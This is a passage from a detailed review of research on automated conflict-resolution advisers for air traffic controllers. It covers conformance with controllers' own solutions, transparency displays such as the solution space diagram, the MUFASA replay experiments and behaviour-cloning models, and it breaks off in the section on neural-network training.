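# Conformance and transparency in machine-learning advice for operators of safety-critical systems

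## What conformance and transparency mean for an automated adviser

An automated adviser is a computer system that recommends actions to a person, such as an air traffic controller, a pilot or a power plant operator, who stays responsible for the outcome. Its advice conforms when it matches what that person would have done unaided. The advice is transparent to the extent that the system shows what it is doing and on what basis. Designers pursue both properties because operators often ignore recommendations they distrust or cannot understand, even when the recommendations are good.

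Most of the research concerns air traffic control, where controllers had problems with earlier advisers. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes how controllers used the User Request Evaluation Tool, a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They found that its warnings often came after they had already seen the problem, and they mostly used it in place of paper flight strips. A later tool called CORA, from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, offered a ranked list of solutions modelled on controllers' strategies. Controllers in small trials generally liked it, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they would have picked themselves, which conformance can reduce. They also kept checking whether the suggested solution would work, and transparency can reduce the need for this.

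### The control task and a worked example

A controller in charge of a block of airspace at cruising height must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of both separations. The controller has to detect it in time, choose which aircraft to move, and decide whether that aircraft should turn, climb, descend or change speed. An advisory proposes which aircraft to move and how, for instance "turn aircraft A right 15 degrees now", and the controller may accept, modify or reject it.

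Suppose two aircraft fly at the same height and at the same speed of 480 knots. A flies east and B flies north, approaching from A's right, and each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross. If nobody acts, they arrive there together in five minutes. The distance between them now is √2 × 40, or 56.6 miles, and from B's point of view A is coming straight in along that line. If A turns by an angle θ, the line of approach swings by θ/2. It swings by half the turn because A's motion relative to B is the difference between two velocities of equal size, and only one of the two has rotated. The smallest distance the aircraft will reach, their closest point of approach or CPA, is therefore

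CPA = √2 × 40 × sin(θ/2)

A turn of 10 degrees gives 4.9 miles, which is just too little. A turn of 15 degrees gives 7.4.

The formula does not depend on which aircraft turns or in which direction. A can turn right to pass behind B or left to pass ahead of it, and B can turn left to pass behind A or right to pass ahead. Any one of these turns, at 15 degrees, leaves the same 7.4 miles between them, as does a right turn of 7.5 degrees by each aircraft.

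The choice has to rest on other considerations. Under international right-of-way rules, A must give way because B is on its right. Westin reports that controllers often prefer to put one aircraft behind the other, regardless of that rule, because they can then stop watching the pair. Passing ahead requires longer monitoring. A is closest to B 4.4 minutes after a 15-degree turn to the right, which takes it behind B, but 5.8 minutes after the same turn to the left, which takes it ahead. Some controllers turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. Slowing A at once by 16 per cent, to about 400 knots, would also produce 5 miles of separation, but aircraft at cruising height can seldom slow down that much. The controller can also wait, but by the time the aircraft are 20 miles from the crossing, the smallest sufficient turn has doubled to just over 20 degrees.

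So more than one turn can meet the safety requirement, and the controller usually chooses among them by habit. An algorithm selects one by weighting criteria such as fuel and detour. Westin points out that any of the turns can be the mathematical optimum, depending on which criteria the designers include and how they weight them.

### Conformance

Westin, who developed the idea of strategic conformance with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, defines it as how closely the automation's "problem-solving style" fits that of the particular person using it. That style includes both the product, which is the solution itself (turn aircraft A behind aircraft B), and the process, which is the reasoning behind the solution (A goes behind because it is slower). An operator sees only the product and infers the process from it, so Westin calls the match in reasoning *apparent*.

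Software can match an operator's solution (the product) without matching the reasoning behind it (the process). A controller might turn aircraft A because the right-of-way rule requires it, while an algorithm turns A because this burns less fuel. Their solutions coincide in this conflict but will differ in the next one where following the rule doesn't save the most fuel. A controller who assumed the software was following the rule will then be surprised. Westin expects a matching product to be most valuable where no objective standard identifies a best solution, so that the operator is the best judge available. Where such a standard exists, he thinks a matching process has more to offer, since software can apply the operator's own criteria more consistently than the operator does.

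Experiments need a scale for conformance, and Westin's has five levels. The top level is an exact replay of the controller's own solution. Advisories at the second level differ from that solution in the size of the manoeuvre, those at the third in its direction (left instead of right), and those at the fourth in its type (a speed change instead of a turn). Advisories at the lowest level move the other aircraft. Westin counts the top two levels as conformal. This is fairly coarse, because a 15-degree right turn and a 40-degree right turn by the same aircraft both conform to the same habit, although in the example the first leaves 7.4 miles between the aircraft and the second leaves 19.

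Conformance is a match with an individual, so the same advisory can conform for one controller and not for another. Personal advisories follow one controller's habits, group advisories follow the pooled behaviour of many, and optimal advisories follow set objectives without regard to habit, though they may match it by chance. CORA was a group design whose developers looked for about four solutions per conflict that would suit some 80 per cent of controllers. Local customs still differed, however, and controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft where those in Malmö changed the aircraft's altitude.

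Personal advice also depends on two assumptions about controllers that may be false. Each controller must solve the same conflict in much the same way on different days, or there is no style to match. Controllers must also differ from one another, or a single group model would serve everyone.

### Transparency and explanation

The literature on transparency uses its terms inconsistently. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, collected published definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that each of the four had been used to mean how well people understand the system. He proposes separating what a system does from what its user knows as a result. Transparency is disclosing information and explainability is clarifying it, while interpretability and understandability describe the user's knowledge.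 In his example, a rescue robot discloses a decision by telling its team to search the kitchen, and clarifies it by adding that the sensors show two trapped people there. This scheme is useful because a display can count as transparent even if the operator learns nothing from it, and researchers can test for this experimentally.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) use "transparency" for information about what a system is doing and how it works, and "explainability" for information about why it did one thing and not another. They give examples to show that a system can have either without the other. A conflict detector that exposes a neural network too complex for any controller to follow is transparent but explains nothing. A detector that reports that flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, but hides its proprietary logic,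 explains something without being transparent.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the United States military, instead distinguishes display transparency from explanation by time. Display transparency shows the operator the system's actions as they happen, whereas explanation gives the reasons for them afterwards. The review's committee thinks that operators under time pressure will decide mostly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental model of the system for later use. That seems right for a conflict five minutes away, but less so for a plan that an operator has an hour to consider.

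These distinctions overlap enough to give working definitions. Transparency is the broader term, for how much the adviser shows of what it is doing and on what basis. An explanation is information meant to tell the operator why the adviser gave this advisory rather than another. If the advisory is to turn aircraft A 15 degrees right, a drawing of the blocked headings and the predicted separation of 7.4 miles adds transparency, while a note that a left turn would keep the pair converging for another 80 seconds is an explanation.

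*High-level questions*, a page from the European project MAHALO, which built a machine-learning adviser for air traffic controllers, defines conformance as an external, observable match between human and machine solutions. Transparency concerns the inner process behind a solution. Cocchioni et al. (2023) stress that the two can vary independently, so advice may be familiar but opaque, or unfamiliar but well explained. A diagram in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO publication, captions these combinations in the controller's voice. One caption reads "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why", and the "perfect AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller understands. The captions could mislead, because they treat advice that matches the controller's solution as right.

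Conformance and transparency are not fully independent. Westin observes that a familiar solution can work as a kind of transparency, because the controller reads his or her own reasons into it, and these may differ from the adviser's.

### The solution space diagram

The solution space diagram is a display that recurs in this research. Researchers first developed it to help pilots avoid obstacles and later adapted it for controllers. It is an example of ecological interface design, in which the display shows the limits on what an operator can do and lets the operator choose within them.

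Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, and Westin both describe how to construct it. In the right-angle conflict, the controller selects A, and the software draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, then two lines from A that just touch the circle on either side. Any motion of A relative to B that points between these lines will end in a loss of separation. Here the lines lie 5.1 degrees either side of the direct line to B. The software then shifts this wedge by B's velocity to convert relative motion into headings and speeds for A. Finally, it removes speeds below A's minimum or above its maximum.

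The resulting diagram is a ring around A with a shaded wedge across it. Direction from the centre shows heading, distance from the centre shows speed, and an arrow shows A's present velocity. If the tip of the arrow lies in the shading, A is in conflict, and moving it to any unshaded part of the ring would resolve the conflict. At 480 knots, the shading in the example runs from 10.1 degrees left of A's heading to 10.1 degrees right of it, which matches the formula's result. Along the present heading, it covers speeds from about 400 to 575 knots, so a controller can see that a small change of speed will not help.

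To a practised reader, a wider wedge means a nearer aircraft. The wedge opens on the side where the other aircraft is, and its tip marks that aircraft's velocity. Its colour shows how soon separation would be lost, with red for the most urgent. Each additional aircraft adds a wedge, and in heavy traffic the controller looks for the gaps. Westin's team also made a simplified version after Irish controllers asked for less clutter and no second screen. This "heading band" shows only the strip of the ring at the aircraft's current speed. It is easier to read, but it makes it harder to tell which aircraft is blocking which part of the band.

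The diagram is limited as an aid to understanding. It does not show altitude, as Nunes and colleagues note, so it leaves out climbs and descents. It shows how to get out of the conflict but not when to turn back towards the route. It also assumes that all other aircraft hold their course and speed, and Westin's version leaves out conflicts more than eight minutes away.

Westin assesses the diagram against three criteria from research on tutoring software. The diagram does well on whether users can understand the surrounding domain, here the traffic and its constraints, and it passes on whether actions on the display correspond to actions in the world. It does less well on whether users can see the system's own reasoning. This matters when an advisory appears in the diagram as a coloured line. The controller can see that the advisory will resolve the conflict because the line ends in open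 space, but a line for the opposite turn would end in open space too. The diagram therefore gives the controller good evidence that an advisory is safe, but almost no information about why the adviser preferred it to the alternatives.

### What counts as success

MAHALO's research question lists understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance as separate outcomes. Keeping them separate is useful because a design can improve one and worsen another.

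| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The operator carries out the advisory | Share of advisories accepted |
| Agreement | The operator thinks the advisory is a good solution | Rating, for example from 1 to 100 |
| Trust | The operator is willing to depend on the adviser | Questionnaire |
| Understanding | The operator knows what the adviser is doing and why | Questionnaire, sometimes interviews |
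| Workload | The effort that the task costs the operator | Self-rated effort or difficulty |
| Appropriate reliance | The operator accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice | Rates of correct use and correct rejection |
| Joint performance | The quality of the result that operator and adviser reach together | Losses of separation, closest approach, extra distance flown |

Acceptance is the easiest to record, because the controller presses one button or another. But Westin found that controllers occasionally accepted advisories they disagreed with, or rejected ones they agreed with. He suspects that trust plays a part, and says some may have accepted advisories simply to save effort. A controller who accepts most of a system's advisories might also still oppose installing it, and Westin knew of no study that had established a link between accepting individual advisories and accepting the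 system.

The gap between acceptance and appropriate reliance is more serious. Suppose that 80 of 100 advisories are right and 20 are wrong. An operator who accepts them all has an acceptance rate of 100 per cent and catches no errors. Another who accepts 76 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 81 per cent and catches 15 of the 20 errors. An evaluation based on acceptance would rate the first operator's adviser higher. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can reveal the difference between the two operators, and Westin deliberately left wrong advice out. His advisories always resolved the conflict, and he told the controllers so, to keep differences in trust from affecting the comparison. That was a sensible control for his question, but it means that his acceptance figures measure willingness to take safe advice and don't show whether controllers would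 catch bad advice.

Questionnaires on understanding have a similar weakness because they record only whether people feel they understand. Evidence on workload is mixed. The National Academies cite one study in which information about the system's uncertainty increased workload and several in which greater transparency did not.

Even joint performance needs to be measured with care. In the right-angle example, an 11-degree turn leaves 5.4 miles between the aircraft and a 15-degree turn leaves 7.4. Both meet the separation requirement, and although the larger turn looks safer, it adds more distance to the flight. Westin chose not to use minimum distance as a measure of safety because controllers seem to treat safety as a threshold and start to care about efficiency once they are above it.

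### The case for each design

The argument for conformance is mostly that it saves time. A controller has seconds to assess an advisory and can check a familiar one quickly, because he or she has in effect already thought it through. Westin draws on arguments that Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn assembled for CORA, that controllers' strategies have held up over years of use and that failures are easier to spot in an adviser that normally behaves like a good controller. Early results suggest that conformance increases acceptance. In Westin's first experiment, controllers took advice more often when it replayed their own solutions.

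Kirwan and Flynn also listed objections, the bluntest being that software which copies controllers has no advantage over them and will repeat their mistakes. Nunes and colleagues agree about the mistakes and name suboptimal actions as the main drawback of a fully conformal adviser. Westin answers that an adviser can still be faster and steadier than a person, free attention for other work, and propose something in the controller's style that the controller had not thought of. Proposing such a solution requires matching the controller's process, which is far harder than copying past solutions. Westin also acknowledges that conformance may matter mainly while a new system is gaining acceptance, after which its advice could shift gradually towards better strategies.

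Two other concerns are harder to resolve. Controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic to one another, so advice that reinforces each controller's style may make the sector harder for the next one to understand. Conformance can also raise acceptance regardless of the quality of the advice. Westin acknowledges that behaviour which looks good to the operator can conceal poor performance.

Transparency rests on the opposite premise, that an adviser should find better solutions than the operator would. Better advice will often depart from the operator's habits, so the operator needs reasons to accept it. Nunes and colleagues therefore propose using one model that seeks optimal solutions and giving the controller enough context to understand and monitor it. Designers first have to define "better", though. If the algorithm recommends a left turn because of how it weights fuel, a good explanation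 reveals that weighting, and the controller may reasonably reject the advice because fuel is not the priority that afternoon. Acceptance figures would count this as a rejection even though transparency had succeeded.

The explanations that make an adviser transparent take time to read, and the National Academies doubt that operators can absorb extensive ones when workload is high. They also cite evidence that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system, even when the explanations contain nothing new. An explanation can therefore make bad advice easier to accept, as a familiar solution does.

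An adviser could combine conformance and transparency, since one suits advice that agrees with the operator and the other suits advice that does not. The MAHALO project examined whether controllers need both and what the trade-offs are. Fennedy and colleagues found that controllers felt less need for an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment, which suggests that each property can partly substitute for the other. Westin had similarly conjectured that whether the advice is familiar should matter less when the interface shows more. If he is right, the gap in acceptance between conformal and nonconformal advisories should shrink as the display becomes more transparent.

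## Replaying controllers' own solutions: the MUFASA experiments

To test whether controllers prefer conformal advice, researchers need an adviser that reliably gives it. CORA did not, because a list of solutions that suits most controllers may contain none that a particular controller would choose. MUFASA, a project within SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, used controllers' own solutions instead of building an adviser. Its researchers recorded how each controller resolved a set of conflicts by hand, and weeks later replayed those solutions to the same controller as a computer's advice. Westin took the idea from an experiment in which Fuld and colleagues had replayed operators' own performance to them, in unrecognisable form, as if automation had produced it.

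### How the replays worked

The main experiment ran over four weeks. In the first week, each controller worked through 16 two-minute traffic scenarios with the heading-band version of the solution space diagram but no advice. Controllers had to send every aircraft to its exit point and keep all of them 5 miles apart. All aircraft were fixed at one altitude, so controllers could resolve conflicts only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. The simulation ran at four times real speed, so each scenario covered eight minutes of traffic.

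There were only four scenarios, and each controller met each of them four times. The researchers designed one conflict for each scenario and added other aircraft to distract from it. To disguise the repeats, they rotated the whole picture and renamed the entry and exit points. Rotation changes how a conflict looks on the screen but preserves its angles, distances and speeds, so the same manoeuvres still resolve it.

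Over the next two weeks, the researchers coded each solution by which aircraft the controller had moved, in which direction, and whether by a turn, a speed change or both. They then prepared a set of advisories for each controller. Half came from the controller's own solutions to the same conflict, and half from colleagues' different but workable solutions.

In the fourth week, the controllers faced the same conflicts again with what they believed was an automated aid. A beep sounded, the diagram opened around one of the two aircraft, and an orange line or ring showed the proposed heading or speed. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advisory. Accepting it carried out the manoeuvre at once, while rejecting it left the controller free to try something else. After each scenario, controllers rated how much they agreed with the advisory and how difficult the scenario was.

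Suppose one controller turned aircraft B to the right in the first week, while a colleague slowed aircraft A. In the fourth week, an advisory to turn B right would be conformal for the first controller and nonconformal for the colleague, and an advisory to slow A would be the reverse. The method's main strength is that the same manoeuvre can appear in both conditions, so a preference for conformal advice is less likely to be simply a preference for better advice.

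The disguise worked. In interviews afterwards, controllers said that they had not recognised any advisory as their own earlier solution.

### What the 16 controllers accepted

The 16 participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland and averaged only two and a half years' experience. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes them as professional controllers, which is broadly right, though three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training and one worked in an airport tower.

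Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of conformal advisories and 56.6 per cent of nonconformal ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, 18 percentage points, in about one in 200 such experiments (p = .005). Controllers also rated their agreement with conformal advisories higher, by nearly half a standard deviation.

Controllers also answered conformal advisories faster, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9 for nonconformal ones. This was partly because they rejected more of the nonconformal advisories, and rejecting advice took longer than accepting it. But they were also faster when comparing only acceptances (4.4 seconds against 5.0) or only rejections (6.0 against 7.2). Westin infers that controllers were not accepting advice blindly, since blind acceptance should take equally long whatever the advice. This is reasonable, although it rests on a difference of 0.6 seconds in acceptance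 times.

Conformance made no difference to how difficult controllers found the scenarios. This is weak evidence about workload, because the rating covered two minutes and the advisory was on the screen for at most 15 seconds of that time.

The totals imply 32 advisories per controller, or 512 in all, although Westin describes only 16 scenarios each in the final week. Each controller probably completed all 16 under each of two rules. Under one rule, an unanswered advisory lapsed after 15 seconds, and under the other it took effect automatically. The researchers wanted to know whether giving the automation this extra authority would reduce acceptance. But controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two rules rarely led to different outcomes, and Westin merged the results.

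### The effect of traffic

Traffic made about as much difference as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in the busier scenarios, which had 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and 57.0 per cent in the quieter ones, which had 3 to 8. They also gave higher agreement ratings in heavy traffic.

Westin interprets this in two ways. When he reports the experiment, he suspects that controllers under time pressure stopped evaluating the advice too early. In the thesis's closing discussion, he argues instead that they evaluated it adequately and had time in light traffic to try alternatives. These interpretations have opposite implications for safety. If controllers stopped checking when busy, they would also have accepted bad advice, and the experiment could not have revealed this because it included no bad advice.

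Another possible explanation is that the busy and quiet scenarios contained different conflicts, and those in the busy scenarios had more obvious solutions. When controllers resolved the conflicts by hand, the same aircraft ended up in front in 92 and 94 per cent of solutions in the busy scenarios, against 64 and 77 per cent in the quiet ones. Controllers also usually acted before the conflict alarm sounded in the quiet scenarios and after it in the busy ones, so a controller in light traffic may already have had a plan when the advisory arrived. Any of these differences could have lowered acceptance in the quiet scenarios, even if time pressure had no effect.

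The effect of conformance also varied with traffic, though not to a statistically significant degree. The gap in agreement between conformal and nonconformal advice was nearly twice as large in light traffic as in heavy traffic, while the gap in response time was larger in heavy traffic. The experiment is too small to establish why, but one plausible explanation is that busy controllers benefited from conformance mainly by saving time, while unhurried ones cared mainly about whether they liked the solution.

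### Other explanations for the preference

Westin acknowledges several weaknesses in the design. The manual sessions always came before the sessions with advice, because the researchers had to record solutions before replaying them. By the fourth week, each controller had already seen each conflict four times. An advisory could therefore match an answer the controller had practised on that conflict rather than the controller's general style.

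The instructions may also have distorted the comparison between conformal and nonconformal advice, although Westin sees no reason why they should have. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, but not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. A controller who is looking for a preferred solution will judge the advisory against it and more readily accept one that matches. The difference in acceptance might be smaller in a control room where controllers were told to take any safe advice promptly.

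Because the advice always worked, rejecting it was also largely a matter of preference. The experiment shows which of two safe proposals a controller prefers.

Controllers' own solutions were also often the popular ones, so some of the preference for conformal advice may have been a preference for the usual answer. In one of the four conflicts, controllers moved the same aircraft first in 73 per cent of their manual solutions. Most controllers' conformal advisories for that conflict would therefore have matched the majority's choice, and their contrasting advisories had to come from the minority. Group advisories, based on what most controllers do, would have separated the two preferences, but the experiment had none. The distinction matters for design because a single model of the typical controller is much easier to build than a model of each one.

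### Controllers who rejected themselves

The researchers were most interested in how often controllers rejected their own solutions. Controllers rejected 64 of 256 conformal advisories, or a quarter. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page for the follow-up research, gives the number as 61, or 23.8 per cent. The thesis's figure of 64 fits its other totals, since 192 conformal and 145 nonconformal acceptances add up to the 337 it reports overall. The difference of three does not affect the argument.

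Controllers rejected 111 of the 256 advisories based on colleagues' solutions. They rejected advisories based on their own solutions considerably less often, but still rejected a substantial share of them.

It is also doubtful that all 256 were the controllers' own solutions. The researchers had planned to replay each solution exactly, assuming that controllers would resolve a conflict by moving one aircraft once. But many controllers moved both aircraft, changed their minds halfway, or created a new conflict with a third aircraft. In such cases, the researchers kept as many features of the solution as would still work. Each advisory appeared in the diagram of a single aircraft, but in one of the four conflicts 59 per cent of the manual solutions had moved both. A controller who liked to split a detour between two aircraft may have received only half of that solution as an advisory and reasonably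 disliked it.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn set out to explain the self-rejections. They considered three possible explanations: controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might object to advice from a machine, or the display might fail to show them why the solution was good. The fourteen Swedish participants were nine trainees and five experienced controllers. The researchers measured consistency from recordings of the participants' manual solutions. They then tested the effect of the advice's supposed source on the experienced controllers and the effect of the display on the trainees.

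All 14 participants faced the same conflict, a right-angle crossing at equal speeds like the one in the worked example. The experimenters made it symmetrical so that controllers would be free to follow their habits. The simulation ran at twice real speed instead of four times, and participants had 30 seconds to answer an advisory.

### Consistency

Whether a controller is consistent depends on how one describes the solutions. Turning aircraft A behind aircraft B and turning B ahead of A are different manoeuvres, but both leave A behind B. Turning A behind B and turning B behind A leave the aircraft in opposite orders, but in both cases the controller sends the aircraft they move behind the other. Westin therefore classified each solution by the manoeuvre, by the tactic (whether the first aircraft moved goes ahead or behind) and by the resulting order of the two aircraft. He counted a controller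 as consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of the four repetitions.

All 14 participants were consistent under at least one way of describing their solutions. Seven usually sent the first aircraft behind, four usually sent it ahead, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers and six of the nine trainees therefore had a usual tactic. Few participants consistently chose the same combination of aircraft, type of manoeuvre and direction, and none consistently chose the same heading, either exactly or within a 10-degree band.

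The test for consistency is lenient. A controller who chose between ahead and behind at random would make the same choice at least three times out of four, and so pass, 62.5 per cent of the time. Eleven of the 14 controllers passed. If all 14 had chosen at random, about nine would have passed on average, and 11 or more would have passed about one time in six. Better evidence for real habits is that ten of the 14 did the same thing all four times by at least one description. Random choice between two options would produce that one time in eight for a single description, but several descriptions gave each controller several chances. Westin says that about 20 repetitions per person would have been preferable to four.

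He also analysed the manual solutions of the original 16 controllers, who had each solved four different conflicts four times. In one conflict, he counted 32 different solutions among 63 recordings, even ignoring differences in exact heading and speed. In another, all 16 controllers consistently put the same aircraft in front, so a personal model would add little there, at least for deciding the order of the aircraft. The case for personal advice is stronger in a third conflict, where seven controllers usually sent the first aircraft ahead and five usually sent it behind.

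Controllers also described their own habits inaccurately. In the Swedish experiment, seven participants regularly resolved a conflict between two aircraft, A and B, by sending A behind B. When the researchers later showed participants a still picture of the same conflict and asked what they would do, nobody proposed sending A behind B, and four proposed sending B behind A. Developers who want to match a controller's style would do better to observe the controller's decisions than to ask about them.

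From these findings, Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers varied their solutions enough that this could have caused the self-rejections. A controller who keeps to a habit three times out of four counts as consistent, but would still want a different solution the fourth time. The original experiment collected the data needed to test this directly, by checking whether controllers rejected more replays of the conflicts they had solved in several ways. Westin analyses the manual solutions and the rejections separately, so the link remains an inference.

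### The source of the advice

The five experienced controllers received the same kinds of advisory under two labels. In one session, the researchers told them that another air traffic controller had made all the advisories, and in the other that automation had. The word "Human" or "Automation" also appeared in the window with the accept and reject buttons. Each controller answered one conformal and one nonconformal advisory under each label, for 20 answers in all.

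They accepted 19 of the 20, rejecting only a conformal advisory with the automation label. With so few rejections, the results could not show an effect of either the label or conformance, and the researchers did not attempt a statistical test.

When asked to mark a point on a line between the two sources, participants leaned slightly towards the supposed human as safer, more efficient and more pleasant to work with again. They leaned most strongly when asked whose solutions were more like their own. Two of the five participants gave neutral answers throughout, so these averages reflect the opinions of three people. On a standard trust questionnaire, participants rated the two sources about equally.

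The controllers accepted nearly every advisory, and two of the five said they had accepted some they disagreed with. One said that he or she "had no reason to distrust them", which was true, since the researchers had promised that all the advice was safe. Timing may also have contributed to the high acceptance rate. In the manual sessions, no one had acted on the conflict before 32 seconds, and the average was 53. The researchers presented the advisory after 20 seconds so that it would arrive before the controller had decided what to do, and a controller without a plan has nothing to compare the advice with.

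The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting bias against machines. In the research Westin reviews, people often trust automation highly at first, then lose trust more sharply after it makes a mistake than they would with a human adviser. The results don't support the idea that controllers rejected their own solutions out of hostility to automation, but the experiment could easily have missed such hostility because its advisers never made a mistake.

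### The display

The nine trainees used both the heading band, which is limited to the aircraft's current speed, and the full solution space diagram. Each trainee answered four advisories, one conformal and one nonconformal with each display.

Trainees accepted 14 of the 18 conformal advisories (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 nonconformal ones (66.7 per cent). The difference of two advisories (11 percentage points) was not statistically significant. Trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each version of the display, so the richer one had no effect on acceptance.

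The trainees nevertheless preferred the full diagram. They found it more cluttered, but also more helpful for resolving conflicts and better at showing the available options. They also said it helped them understand why the system had suggested a particular solution. This last answer deserves some suspicion, because every advisory was a replay of the trainee's own or another participant's usual solution, not the output of a system. Trainees apparently mistook the diagram's evidence that a solution would work for an explanation of why it had been chosen.

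Trainees also tended to use more speed changes with the full diagram, which makes such solutions visible, although three people accounted for most of the increase. This complicates the comparison, because the researchers had recorded the trainees' habits with the heading band. A turn that matched a trainee's habit on that display might no longer match what the same trainee would do after seeing that a small speed change would suffice. In line with this, agreement ratings with the full diagram were highest for nonconformal advisories, though again not significantly so. Westin concludes that changing the interface can invalidate a personal model. An air traffic service that upgraded its screens might have to relearn its controllers' habits.

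He had predicted that conformance would matter less with the more transparent display, and he rejects that hypothesis based on these results. But the data are hardly enough to confirm or reject it, because each combination of display and advisory type had only nine answers. One trainee answering differently would have shifted a rate by 11 percentage points.

### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation of the self-rejections is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. This overlaps with the possibility that the replays were a poor match, and the two are hard to distinguish. If a controller solves a conflict in three different ways, no single recording can serve as the controller's "own" solution in the experiment. The researchers had also defined conformal advice by the manoeuvre used, so a controller whose real habit was to send the first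 aircraft behind, whichever aircraft that was, could have received a manoeuvre that they had used once and did not particularly favour.

Response times hint at this mismatch. Controllers rejected conformal advice faster than nonconformal advice. Westin had expected the opposite, because a solution far from their own should be easy to recognise as wrong for them. He suspects that some of the rejected conformal advisories were further from the controller's preference than the average nonconformal one. Each scenario also continued after the conflict was resolved, so controllers saw how their manual solutions turned out. A controller who saw a turn work out badly in the first week would have good reason to reject it as advice in the fourth.

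The instructions may also explain some rejections. The researchers had encouraged controllers to find something better, and controllers with time to spare lost little by rejecting an adequate solution. This explanation doesn't assume that controllers were inconsistent or distrustful, and none of the follow-ups tested it.

Westin and colleagues do not think their results are enough to blame either the source or the display. That is reasonable for the display, since the richer version left acceptance unchanged. But both versions left out the adviser's reasons, so the study does not rule out that an explanation would have led controllers to accept some of the advisories they rejected. Whether the source matters remains an open question, since 19 of 20 advisories were accepted.

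### How well the main effect was replicated

| Experiment | Participants | Conformal advisories accepted | Nonconformal advisories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 16 Irish controllers | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Source study | 5 experienced Swedish controllers | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Display study | 9 Swedish trainees | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |

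Westin and colleagues say they replicated the increase in acceptance with conformance, though they note that the gap was much smaller among the trainees than in the original study. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a later paper on the trainees, reports that the effect was not significant. This more cautious conclusion is right, since participants in the two follow-ups together accepted 23 of 28 conformal advisories and 22 of 28 nonconformal ones.

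Experienced Swedish controllers agreed slightly less with conformal advisories than with nonconformal ones. Trainees answered nonconformal advisories faster with the heading band and conformal ones faster with the full diagram, but neither difference was significant. Westin nevertheless concludes from the three experiments that conformance improves acceptance, agreement and response time among experienced controllers and trainees alike, a claim that only the first experiment is strong enough to support.

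The follow-ups do not refute the original result either. They were far too small to detect a gap of 18 percentage points reliably, and the experienced controllers accepted so much of the advice that a gap that large could not have appeared. Trainees may also have had less settled habits for the advice to match.

The experiments also differed in how closely the advisories matched controllers' own solutions, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to build a conformal adviser. In the main study, the researchers matched each advisory to what the controller had done in that scenario, and made the match exact when they could. In the follow-ups, they used an "averaged" solution based on the participant's pattern over four attempts. A working adviser would have to do something similar, because it will encounter conflicts that the controller has never solved and must predict the solution from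 past behaviour. The evidence for conformance is therefore clearest for replays, which no working adviser could produce, and much weaker for the approximations such an adviser would have to use.

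## Training a model to solve conflicts as a particular controller would

Several teams have trained models on a controller's past decisions to predict how he or she would resolve a new conflict, a method known as behaviour cloning. The models do reasonably well in simplified traffic, but their accuracy depends heavily on how consistent the controller is.

### From a recording to an advisory

Ordinary traffic records are a limited source of training examples. Guleria, Tran and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that these records contain no conflicts, because controllers have already resolved them. Guleria (2024) adds in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, that controllers turn aircraft for many other reasons, and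 that one controller's strategy is hard to pick out from the records.

Most teams therefore record controllers in a simulator. Bastas and colleagues instead used real-world data in *Data-driven prediction of Air Traffic Controller* (2022), and predicted controllers' reactions with very high accuracy. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, they mainly predicted when a controller would act. Their later models, which predicted what the controller would do, had trouble with the exact values for turns, probably because they had too few examples.

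*Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to record decisions. Each time a participant gave an aircraft a command, the simulator saved the command with a picture of that aircraft's solution space diagram. In the right-angle crossing described earlier, one example would pair aircraft A's diagram with the command "turn right 15 degrees".

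The researchers then convert each command into labels. Van Rooijen's team labelled the type of command (a turn, a speed change or an instruction to fly directly to a point), its direction and its size. The team sorted turns into only three sizes: up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45, and more than 45. Such wide categories make it easy to score a match. In the example, the middle category ranges from a turn that leaves 4.9 miles between the aircraft, which is too little, to one that leaves almost 22.

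The MAHALO team later used 16 labels for turns, most of them five degrees wide, as Westin, Borst and colleagues explain in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In the example, their label for right turns of 11 to 15 degrees would cover separations from 5.4 to 7.4 miles. Narrower labels describe a controller's preference better but leave fewer examples of each.

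Van Rooijen and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which suit images because they pass small filters over a picture to detect edges and corners, then combine these into larger shapes. The network's final layer gives a probability for each label, for instance 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss over all the examples, where the loss for one example is

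loss = −ln(probability the network gave to what the participant did)

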